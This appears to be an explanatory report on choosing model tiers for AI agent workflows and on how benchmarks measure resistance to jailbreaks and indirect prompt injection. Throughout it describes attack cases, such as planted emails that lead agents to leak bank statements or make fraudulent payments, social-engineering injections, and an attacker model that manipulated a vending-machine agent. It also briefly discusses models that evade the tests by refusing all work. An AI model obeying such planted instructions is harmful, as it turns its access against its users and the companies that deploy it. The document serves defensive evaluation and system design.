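# Choosing language models for agent workflows: model tiers and resistance to jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

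## Agents, model tiers and the two kinds of attack

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, over several turns. The model only takes in and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, feeds the model its inputs, runs whatever tool the model's output calls for, and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next turn. Products built on agents often divide a job among several model calls. This arrangement is called an agent workflow, and each call is a workflow step with its own instructions, inputs and tools. Each step can also have its own model, because AI developers sell models in tiers that run from small and cheap to large and expensive.

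The choice of model tier affects security as well as cost. An agent reads text that strangers wrote and has permissions that attackers would like to use, and models differ in how easily hostile text diverts them from their task.

A company's mail assistant might work in three steps. The reading step opens every incoming message and notes who sent it, what the sender wants and by when. The planning step uses those notes and the user's standing instructions to decide what to do about each message. The acting step then sends replies, pays invoices and deletes unneeded messages. If the builder has kept the steps properly separate, only the reading step handles raw text from outside, and only the acting step can change anything outside the workflow.

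### Tiers, prices and why builders mix them

A model tier is a model's place in one developer's range, by capability and price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for the tokens a model produces than for those it receives.

The table below gives standard rates for early December 2026. The Claude rows follow Anthropic's *Models overview*. Prices for OpenAI's two newest models, released on 17 November, are from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, which took them from the company's announcement. The GPT-6 Luna price is from OpenAI's September price list, and the GPT-6.1 Terra price is from a comparison by the automation company Zapier. OpenAI describes each model's intended use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and in a developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. The Gemini prices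 are from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The Gemini models' intended uses are from Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, and from TrustList's directory entry *Gemini 4 Neon*, which summarises how Google positions the other two Gemini models.

| Developer | Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Demanding reasoning, long agentic work |
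| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Long-running coding and knowledge work |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | Balance of speed and intelligence |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 / $0.50 | High-volume classification, extraction, routing |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | Hardest projects |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | Everyday work |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | Visual reasoning, computer use, writing |
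| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | Focused, high-volume tasks |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | Hardest long tasks |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | Complex coding and analysis |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | Fast everyday work |

Google also sells Gemini 4 Argon at Carbon's price and still lists older, cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 and $1.50. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the most expensive model costs eighty times as much per token as the cheapest, while within Gemini 4 it costs less than three times as much.

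A vendor's current models rarely all come from the same release. OpenAI's four models come from three releases, so a builder who moves from Luna to Astra changes generation as well as tier, and either change could explain a difference in behaviour. The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra's token price is a fifth lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but the cost of a task can fall by more. Rojas relays OpenAI's figure that the newer model scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Much of that saving presumably comes from shorter outputs, which OpenAI also advertises.

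Builders still mix tiers because it can save a lot of money, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, and the reading step takes in 1,000 tokens and writes a 50-token note for each. Reading would cost about $100 a day on Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.25 on Claude Haiku 5.5. If 200 of the messages need a decision, and the planning step takes in 5,000 tokens and produces 1,000 for each, planning on Fable 5.2 costs $16 a day. Using Haiku 5.5 for reading and Fable 5.2 for planning therefore costs a little over $17 a day, compared with $116 for using Fable 5.2 for both. The acting step adds little to the cost because it handles only a few dozen payments and replies.

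Speed also favors the lower tiers. Anthropic rates Haiku 5.5 its fastest model and both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as moderate. Google claims that Neon completes tasks three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. A few seconds matter a good deal when someone is watching the screen, but little when an assistant works through mail overnight. A builder who can wait may also get a discount, since Anthropic's *Claude Platform* offers half price for requests sent in batches.

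Developers encourage this division of labour. Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for sub-agents, which handle parts of a larger job in a system of several models. It also offers an "advisor strategy", still in beta, in which a cheaper model does the work and calls a more intelligent one to evaluate its plans or improve the result. The mail assistant might use Haiku as its planner and have it consult Opus before making an unusual payment.

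Anthropic recommends its smallest model for high-volume classification and extraction, which is more or less what the reading step involves. Text from strangers also enters the workflow at this step, so cutting costs tends to put the cheapest model where hostile text first arrives. Whether this is a mistake depends on how well the model handles such text and on what its output can trigger.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

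A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its training or rules forbid. The user is the attacker and works through the conversation, and the harm usually falls on somebody outside it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the July 2026 models Sol, Terra and Luna, treats jailbreaks as prompts that get around a model's training to refuse and draw out harmful assistance. A jailbreak can take several messages, and OpenAI's test simulates attackers who probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate over a conversation. At the company with the mail assistant, an employee might ask for a fraudulent message that would trick customers out of their passwords, be refused, and then repeat the request under a false pretext until the assistant writes it. This would harm the customers, and it would also damage at least the reputations of the model's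 developer and the company whose name is on the assistant.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user through the conversation, but here the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, typically those written by the builder of the workflow. Suppose the builder has told the mail assistant to pay no invoice above a certain sum without a manager's approval, and an employee tells it in the chat that this limit no longer applies. Paying an invoice is legal, so general training against harmful help would not stop the assistant, and the company that deployed it would be harmed. In practice the boundary with jailbreaks is blurry, since a user may attack the builder's instructions to get forbidden help, and can attempt both in a single message.

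In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, to make the agent act against its user. The attacker needs only an email address, not an account with the company or the model's developer, and never takes part in the conversation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example very close to the mail assistant. A user asks an agent to respond to the night's emails, one of which contains text that misleads the model, and the agent searches the mailbox for bank statements and sends them to the attacker. In a milder case, a line planted in an apartment listing might get an agent to recommend that apartment whatever the user's criteria were, and the user may never notice.

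In a workflow of several steps, planted text has to pass through later steps before it does damage. The reading step cannot make payments. But if it copies the attacker's instruction into its notes, or reports as fact that a supplier has changed its bank account, the planning step treats this as trusted input and the acting step receives a plan that includes a payment. The user sees only that the morning's invoices have been processed. Each handover gives a model a chance to catch the problem, but information about where a sentence came from can also be lost there.

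Usage of these terms varies. OpenAI's 2025 explanation traces the name "prompt injection" to the idea of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which covers only the indirect kind. Its guide for builders, *Safety in building agents*, defines prompt injection more broadly, as untrusted text or data that enters an AI system with malicious contents meant to override its instructions, so the term also covers attacks by a hostile user. The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection is worth keeping because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests from its user and still follow a stranger's instruction in an email that doesn't look harmful. For example, "Forward the attached statement to our accountant" reads as an ordinary request and is an attack only because of who wrote it and where the statement would go.

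### Instructions and data in one stream

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can control one remotely by placing text where the application is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated attacks on systems in real use, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

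The blur arises because, on every call, the harness joins the builder's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model processes them by the same computation as everything else. Nothing in that computation restricts which parts of the sequence can act as instructions. Training gives the model a tendency to weight the parts differently, whereas a conventional program could follow a fixed rule.

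In SQL injection, an attack on databases, someone types a fragment of a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. Language models have no equally clean remedy for prompt injection, and in November 2025 OpenAI still described robustness to it as a hard, open problem.

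Model developers instead train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system and developer instructions above the user's and gives tool results, such as the text of an email, no authority of their own. Builders can undermine this hierarchy by inserting untrusted text into developer messages. OpenAI warns against doing so because those messages take precedence over the user's. If the builder of the mail assistant pasted each subject line into the planning step's instructions, anyone who could email the company could give the model instructions with the highest rank available to the builder.

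An email assistant cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a message, because ordinary mail is full of requests that the user wants handled. A colleague might ask for the March figures, for example, or a supplier for payment by Friday. The emails have no authority of their own, but a user who asks for help with them gives them some, and it is often unclear how much. OpenAI therefore advises users against broad requests to review their email and take whatever action is needed, because so much latitude makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. The same ambiguity arises when software agents read project files that contain legitimate guidance for them. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit such files for GPT-6 Astra, which is better at following instructions in general and can also be more sensitive to those it finds in files.

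So to resist injected instructions, a model has to judge whose wishes a piece of text expresses, and it seems natural to expect a more capable model to do this better. OpenAI's advice to builders roughly fits that expectation. It recommends GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, particularly for higher-risk workflows, which it says are more robust against jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. But that advice is older than any model in the table above, and it recommends a small model alongside a large one, so it is as much about generation as about tier. Higher-priced models also don't always score better. On one injection test in July 2026, where higher is better, OpenAI measured 0.946 for the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.910 for the flagship Sol. Does paying for a higher tier actually get a builder a more resistant agent, and against which of these attacks?

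## How resistance to injected instructions is measured

Readers can interpret a published score only if they know how the test was run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that an automated attacker succeeded against the model in 0.56% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports that a newer attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, also across 40 coding scenarios. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could conclude either that injection is nearly solved or that the model is too vulnerable to be given access to email.

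### The parts of a test

The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as processing invoices, and plants an instruction in the material the agent will read while doing it. The instruction calls for an action the user would not want, such as a payment to an unknown account. The attacker who writes it may be a person or a program, with a given amount of knowledge about the target and a given number of tries. A judge decides whether the agent took the unwanted action, and the tester turns the verdicts into a score.

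A model's resistance to injected instructions depends on where they are placed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, plants instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and logs which kind of material the agent was reading at each point. A new version of a model can improve in one of these respects while getting worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test the company ran, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became less resistant to instructions in text that staff paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, so the model presumably gives it some of the user's authority. If employees paste suspicious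 emails into the mail assistant's chat to ask about them, a test built on web pages will miss this risk.

Testers also choose which actions count as harm. INFUSE has 56 attack scenarios in five categories, including data theft, tampering with files and gaining extra permissions. None of the categories covers a subtly biased recommendation, like the one in OpenAI's apartment example. Attacks within a test can also differ in severity, which the success rate doesn't measure. Anthropic checked by hand every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in its September browser test and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

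The attacker's knowledge and number of attempts are the hardest parts of a test to set realistically. In some of Anthropic's tests, the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection with every failed attempt. That seems right for a company's private workflow, but less so for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it without alerting anyone.

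### From InjecAgent and AgentDojo to the 2026 benchmark

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later tests. One of them, *InjecAgent* by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, contains 1,054 test cases in which a tool returns a result with a planted instruction. The instructions are meant either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. Researchers can easily compare many models on the same attacks, but the tool calls are simulated. The test also covers only a single step, so it misses agents that act on a bad instruction several steps after reading it.

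*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, puts the agent into simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts, where its actions change what it sees next. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and researchers can add their own attacks and defences. It also separates three scores that people still use: how often the agent completes its task with no attack present, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Nguyen and colleagues object that the tasks are fixed and that the agent works through tools made for each application, whereas many current agents can run any command on a command line.

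For several releases, Anthropic relied on a later benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), which the security firm Gray Swan maintained with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the unofficial summary page *Gray Swan*, ART had 19 scenarios, and the firm and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in it while evaluating Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then replaced ART with a new benchmark when it released Claude Sonnet 5. Its models had scored at or near the maximum on ART for several releases, so the scores no longer showed how the models differed from one another or from competitors. With 19 scenarios, a few grading errors could easily change a score by more than the differences that remain near the top.

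The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. For the July version, people competing to break models (red-teaming) wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, and Gray Swan kept 1,130 that worked well across several target models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The forbidden actions are irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money.

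Claude models were still vulnerable to injection when ART was retired. In the July card, Gray Swan's automated attacker found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, even when the model reasoned before acting.

### Attempts, scenarios and the k-attempt formula

Testers report attack success in three ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate within k attempts is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once when allowed k attempts at a scenario. A rate per scenario is therefore a rate within k attempts, where k is the number of attempts the tester allowed.

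In the July coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, a rate of 0.56% per attempt. But those successes were spread across 13 scenarios, so the rate per scenario was 32.5%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the attacker's success rate per attempt against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

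It is tempting to work out the rate within k attempts from the rate for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Published figures allow a check. The July IPI results give rates for 1 and 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports figures for 1 and 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its screen with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before acting. The figures in the table were measured without additional safeguards, except possibly those for Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Gray Swan tested as OpenAI serves it to the public.

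| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula gives | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, July 2026 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
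| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-based computer use, February 2026 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows with the number of attempts. Rounding doesn't explain the error. If the true single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.05%, the lowest value that rounds to 3.1%, the formula would still give about 37%.

The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22. The average over all attempts would be 3.1%, as reported. After 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would have succeeded in most of the six weak scenarios and none of the rest, or about 19% of the total, which is close to the reported 20.0%. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but any variation in difficulty makes the success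 rate after 15 attempts lower than it would be if all scenarios were equally hard, because more of the attempts go to scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will. Using similar attacks also lowers this rate, because when one fails, the others probably will too.

The 78.6% rate for Opus 4.6 would match a test in which at least one attack succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, then in three of them no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even though more than one in six attempts succeeded overall.

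So the formula gives a ceiling when scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker does not learn. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that ceiling, because later attempts are better than the first. In either case, a builder cannot safely convert a vendor's single-attempt rate into a 15-attempt rate, or compare one vendor's single-attempt rate with another's 15-attempt rate.

If a criminal sends the same email to 1,000 companies whose agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it, two agents will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all 1,000 companies run the same model in the same product, the email will probably work on almost none of the agents or on a great many at once. The rate per attempt is a reasonable guide to the risk from untargeted mail, provided the test attacks resemble what strangers send. The rate per scenario is more relevant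 when an attacker has a reason to keep trying.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker refines attacks based on how models respond. Static tests take few resources to run, are repeatable, and use the same attacks on every model. They become less informative over time because developers can train models against known attacks, deliberately or not, without making the models better at handling new ones.

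In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods tuned to it, using several kinds of automated search, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people beat every defence they were given. The title refers to the attacker's ability to study a defence after the defender has committed to its design.

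The paper is about defences added to models, most of them research prototypes, so its 90% figure doesn't estimate how often a 2026 flagship model fails. It does show that a near-zero failure rate on a static test is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

Anthropic cites the paper and has made more of its own testing adaptive, though its tests differ in how adaptive they are. For coding, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new ones, so Shade adapts to the scenarios but not to the model under test. For computer use, Anthropic says that the attacker optimises directly against the test cases. The browser test is closer to a static one because, according to the September card, testers generated the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them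 to newer models. In earlier cards Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly. The bounty is the most adaptive of these tests, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

The September card also shows how much the attacker's skill matters. Gray Swan made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking. The new one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The ranking of the models also changed, with Fable 5.1 doing worse than Opus 5 against the old attacker but better against the new one. Anthropic considers the new test a highly permissive stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well, but it will use this version as its main coding benchmark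 from now on. This is sensible even if the absolute rates are unrealistic, because a test that nearly every model passes can't rank them.

### Judges, refusals and unfinished tasks

With thousands of runs, a person can't always judge whether each attack succeeded, so some tests use a program to inspect the result. In AgentDojo, code checks the state of the simulated accounts after the run, for example whether money has left the bank account. Anthropic's browser test also uses a programmatic checker. A program gives the same verdict every time and can't be persuaded to change it, but it only detects what its author thought to check for. If the forbidden action is a transfer to one particular account and the agent sends the money to another, a narrow check would record a successful defence.

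The other option is to have a language model judge the run by reading its record. The model can recognise harm that took an unexpected form, but it can also misread what happened. The record contains the planted instruction, so the judge is exposed to it too.

INFUSE scores runs with both a language-model judge and programs. The judge labels each run as compromised, not compromised or a refusal. It is instructed to count a run as compromised only if the planted text influences what the agent does or decides, not if the agent merely notices, quotes or reasons about it. Mean attack success across the benchmark was 19.6% when scored by the judge and 15.4% when scored by programs. This gap of about four percentage points comes from the scoring method, so a similar difference between two models means little if different judges scored them.

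Even a correct verdict of "not compromised" can cover several outcomes. The agent may have read the planted instruction, ignored it and finished the user's work, which is what a builder means by resistance. It may have refused to continue with any of the task. It may have tried to obey the attacker and failed, because it called the payment tool with the wrong arguments or lost track of what it was doing. Or it may have given up before it reached the planted text.

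These cases matter a great deal when comparing tiers, because a small model that isn't capable enough to carry out an attacker's instruction can look as safe as a large one that recognised the attack. The small model will lose that protection once a newer version becomes more capable. InjecAgent partly addresses this by also reporting attack success among valid outputs only, so that garbled responses don't count as good defence. Anthropic selects its browser scenarios so that the model always encounters the attack. A builder can check for inability by having the user ask for the same action with no attack involved. If the agent can't pay an invoice when its user asks it to, its failure to pay the attacker isn't evidence of resistance.

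Refusals are easier to count, and in INFUSE explicit refusals made up at most 1.0% of runs for every model, so they explain very little of the difference between models. In a test where models refuse more often, an agent with the same attack success rate could be far less useful.

Every attack success rate should be reported with utility under attack, because an agent that does nothing also resists every injection. Nguyen and colleagues run their tasks with and without an attack to measure how much work the attack itself disrupts. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, extra instructions in the prompt cut mean attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but the loss in completed tasks varied from model to model. For the mail assistant, a setting that stops two fraudulent payments a year but leaves one genuine invoice in ten unpaid would probably be switched off within a month. The injection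 tables in Anthropic's July and September cards give attack success but not the share of user tasks completed, so they can't show whether resistance reduces task completion.

### Why figures from different laboratories rarely match

One model's scores are enough to show the problem. The table below gives results for Claude Opus 5 with thinking enabled and without Anthropic's added safeguards against injection.

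| Test | Card | Success per attempt | Success over several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, 28 scenarios | July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| IPI benchmark, 37 scenarios | September | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Coding, older Shade attacker | July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Coding, older Shade attacker | September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
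| Computer use, Shade attacker | July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | September | 0.18% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 |
| Browser use | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 |
| Browser use | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 scenarios within 10 |

Some of this variation comes from the surface (the kind of environment the agent works in) and some from the number of attempts. But the same test also gave different results in cards published less than six weeks apart. The IPI benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Opus 5's 15-attempt rate more than doubled. For the September results, Gray Swan also dropped the models that people had attacked in the competition, because competition attacks are often tailored to those models and put them at a disadvantage.

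For the older coding attacker, the likely cause is a change in what the test measured. From September, Anthropic required external testers to keep on its blocking classifiers, which filter dangerous requests. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Of the requests in that test that received a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's score of 9.26% is therefore almost entirely Opus 4.8's. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may not be a fair sample because the classifier had already diverted most of the traffic. The mixed figure is still the right one for a builder who will get the same fallbacks in production.

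Safeguards can greatly change a result. In the September browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 110 scenarios once Anthropic switched on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. In the July IPI results, Gray Swan tested Claude models without additional safeguards but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may or may not have had some. This difference would, if anything, favor Anthropic's competitors.

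The reasoning setting also affects results, and testers can get it wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking because a default had changed. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's rate without thinking was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% after the September correction.

In OpenAI's scores, by contrast, higher is better. If the 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol is the share of attacks resisted, it corresponds to an attack success rate of 9.0%. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against the same model in 3.1% of single attempts. The two tests use different attacks, so the numbers don't conflict, but they aren't interchangeable either.

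Laboratories also differ in how much they disclose. In February, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 broke results down by surface, number of attempts and safeguards, and said in its headline that only one AI developer published such numbers. Anthropic's July and September cards add rates per scenario and separate results with and without thinking. Its newest card, from November, also has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the whole card. VentureBeat's headline is no longer accurate, and may never have been, since OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 also gives numbers. However, a builder can't tell from a score such as 0.910 what happens on an attacker's fifteenth try. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it claimed increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure in the announcement.

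A test that runs the same attacks against every developer's models is therefore better for comparing developers. The IPI benchmark comes closest, but its attacks are static, and Anthropic, whose models lead the benchmark, publishes the results.

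## Why greater capability can help or hurt

Test scores alone don't explain why one model resists planted instructions better than another. Builders need some idea of the reason because the available models and their scores change every few months. A more capable model should be better at judging whose wishes a text expresses, but it should also be better at carrying out instructions in general, including planted ones. Which effect is stronger seems to depend largely on how the developer trained the model to handle conflicting instructions.

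### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, and OpenAI has since added the developer's rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy role i, the model keeps only the responses that are in both sets:

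Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ

If no response in Bᵢ₋₁ also satisfies role i, the model ignores role i, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if an employee asks the mail assistant to exceed its payment limit, no response can satisfy both the limit and the request, so the assistant ignores the request. If the employee asks for replies in French, the request doesn't conflict with the limit, so the assistant writes in French.

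This rule has a gap when applied literally to tool results. An email that tells the assistant to send a copy of its reply to an outside address may not conflict with anything the builder or user said, since the assistant can both reply and send the copy. So a model also has to learn that tool results have no authority of their own, even where nothing conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests for this by counting obedience to a planted instruction as a failure even when the agent could still finish the user's task.

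Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed their training to avoid several problems. A model may fail a test with conflicting instructions because the task is too hard, rather than because it prioritized the wrong instruction. So they chose easy tasks, such as avoiding a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and wrote short programs to grade the answers. During training, a separate attacker model writes the conflicting message. It tries a draft on the model in training, checks whether the response passed, and revises the draft until it runs out of tries. The model in training then earns a reward for responses that follow the higher-ranked instruction.

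A model could also earn that reward by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The researchers applied the full method to GPT-5-Mini, a small model. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on an internal test of planted instructions rose from 0.44 to 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test on which it already did well, its score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Paid attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, despite trying harder against it. The model's size didn't change, so the gains came from training. It scored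 the same as before on science questions but did slightly worse in a comparison of ordinary chat answers. But when the researchers trained a new attacker model specifically against the finished version, the attacker's success rate kept climbing.

Builders can't get the same effect by explaining the ranking in a prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that this brought little benefit in earlier tests, and that getting models to follow the ranking robustly seems hard without additional training. However, McCauley and colleagues found that sterner warnings about tool results helped some models.

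### GPT-Red

OpenAI's July post *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes adversarial training on a much larger scale. The company trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing all work. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as success.

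OpenAI says this training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

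An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reports that Sol's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it did not simply refuse more.

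These improvements are large, but Sol trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its score against GPT-Red overstates its resistance. The direct attacks are also less relevant to the mail assistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted indirect injections in 99.79% of queries in OpenAI's own tests. If every attack had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 tries. Astra is evidently better at resisting the attacker that OpenAI trained than attacks from outside the company.

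The trend from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 doesn't show that greater capability itself makes models more resistant. OpenAI trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against progressively stronger attackers, while the models were also becoming more capable for other reasons.

### What a stronger model can do better

The best argument for greater capability is that attacks have become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early injections could be plain commands on a web page, and that models became less vulnerable to these as they became smarter. Attackers responded with social engineering, the methods con artists use on people. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, the planted text looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, with a list of routine tasks. The attack worked half the time in testing.

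Such a message contains no suspicious phrase, so a model can detect it only by recognizing that the meeting may never have happened, or that a colleague would have no reason to send employee records to an unfamiliar address. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says that using such a model isn't always feasible or cost-effective. The reasoning is persuasive, though the post gives no measurements that separate the effect of intelligence from that of training.

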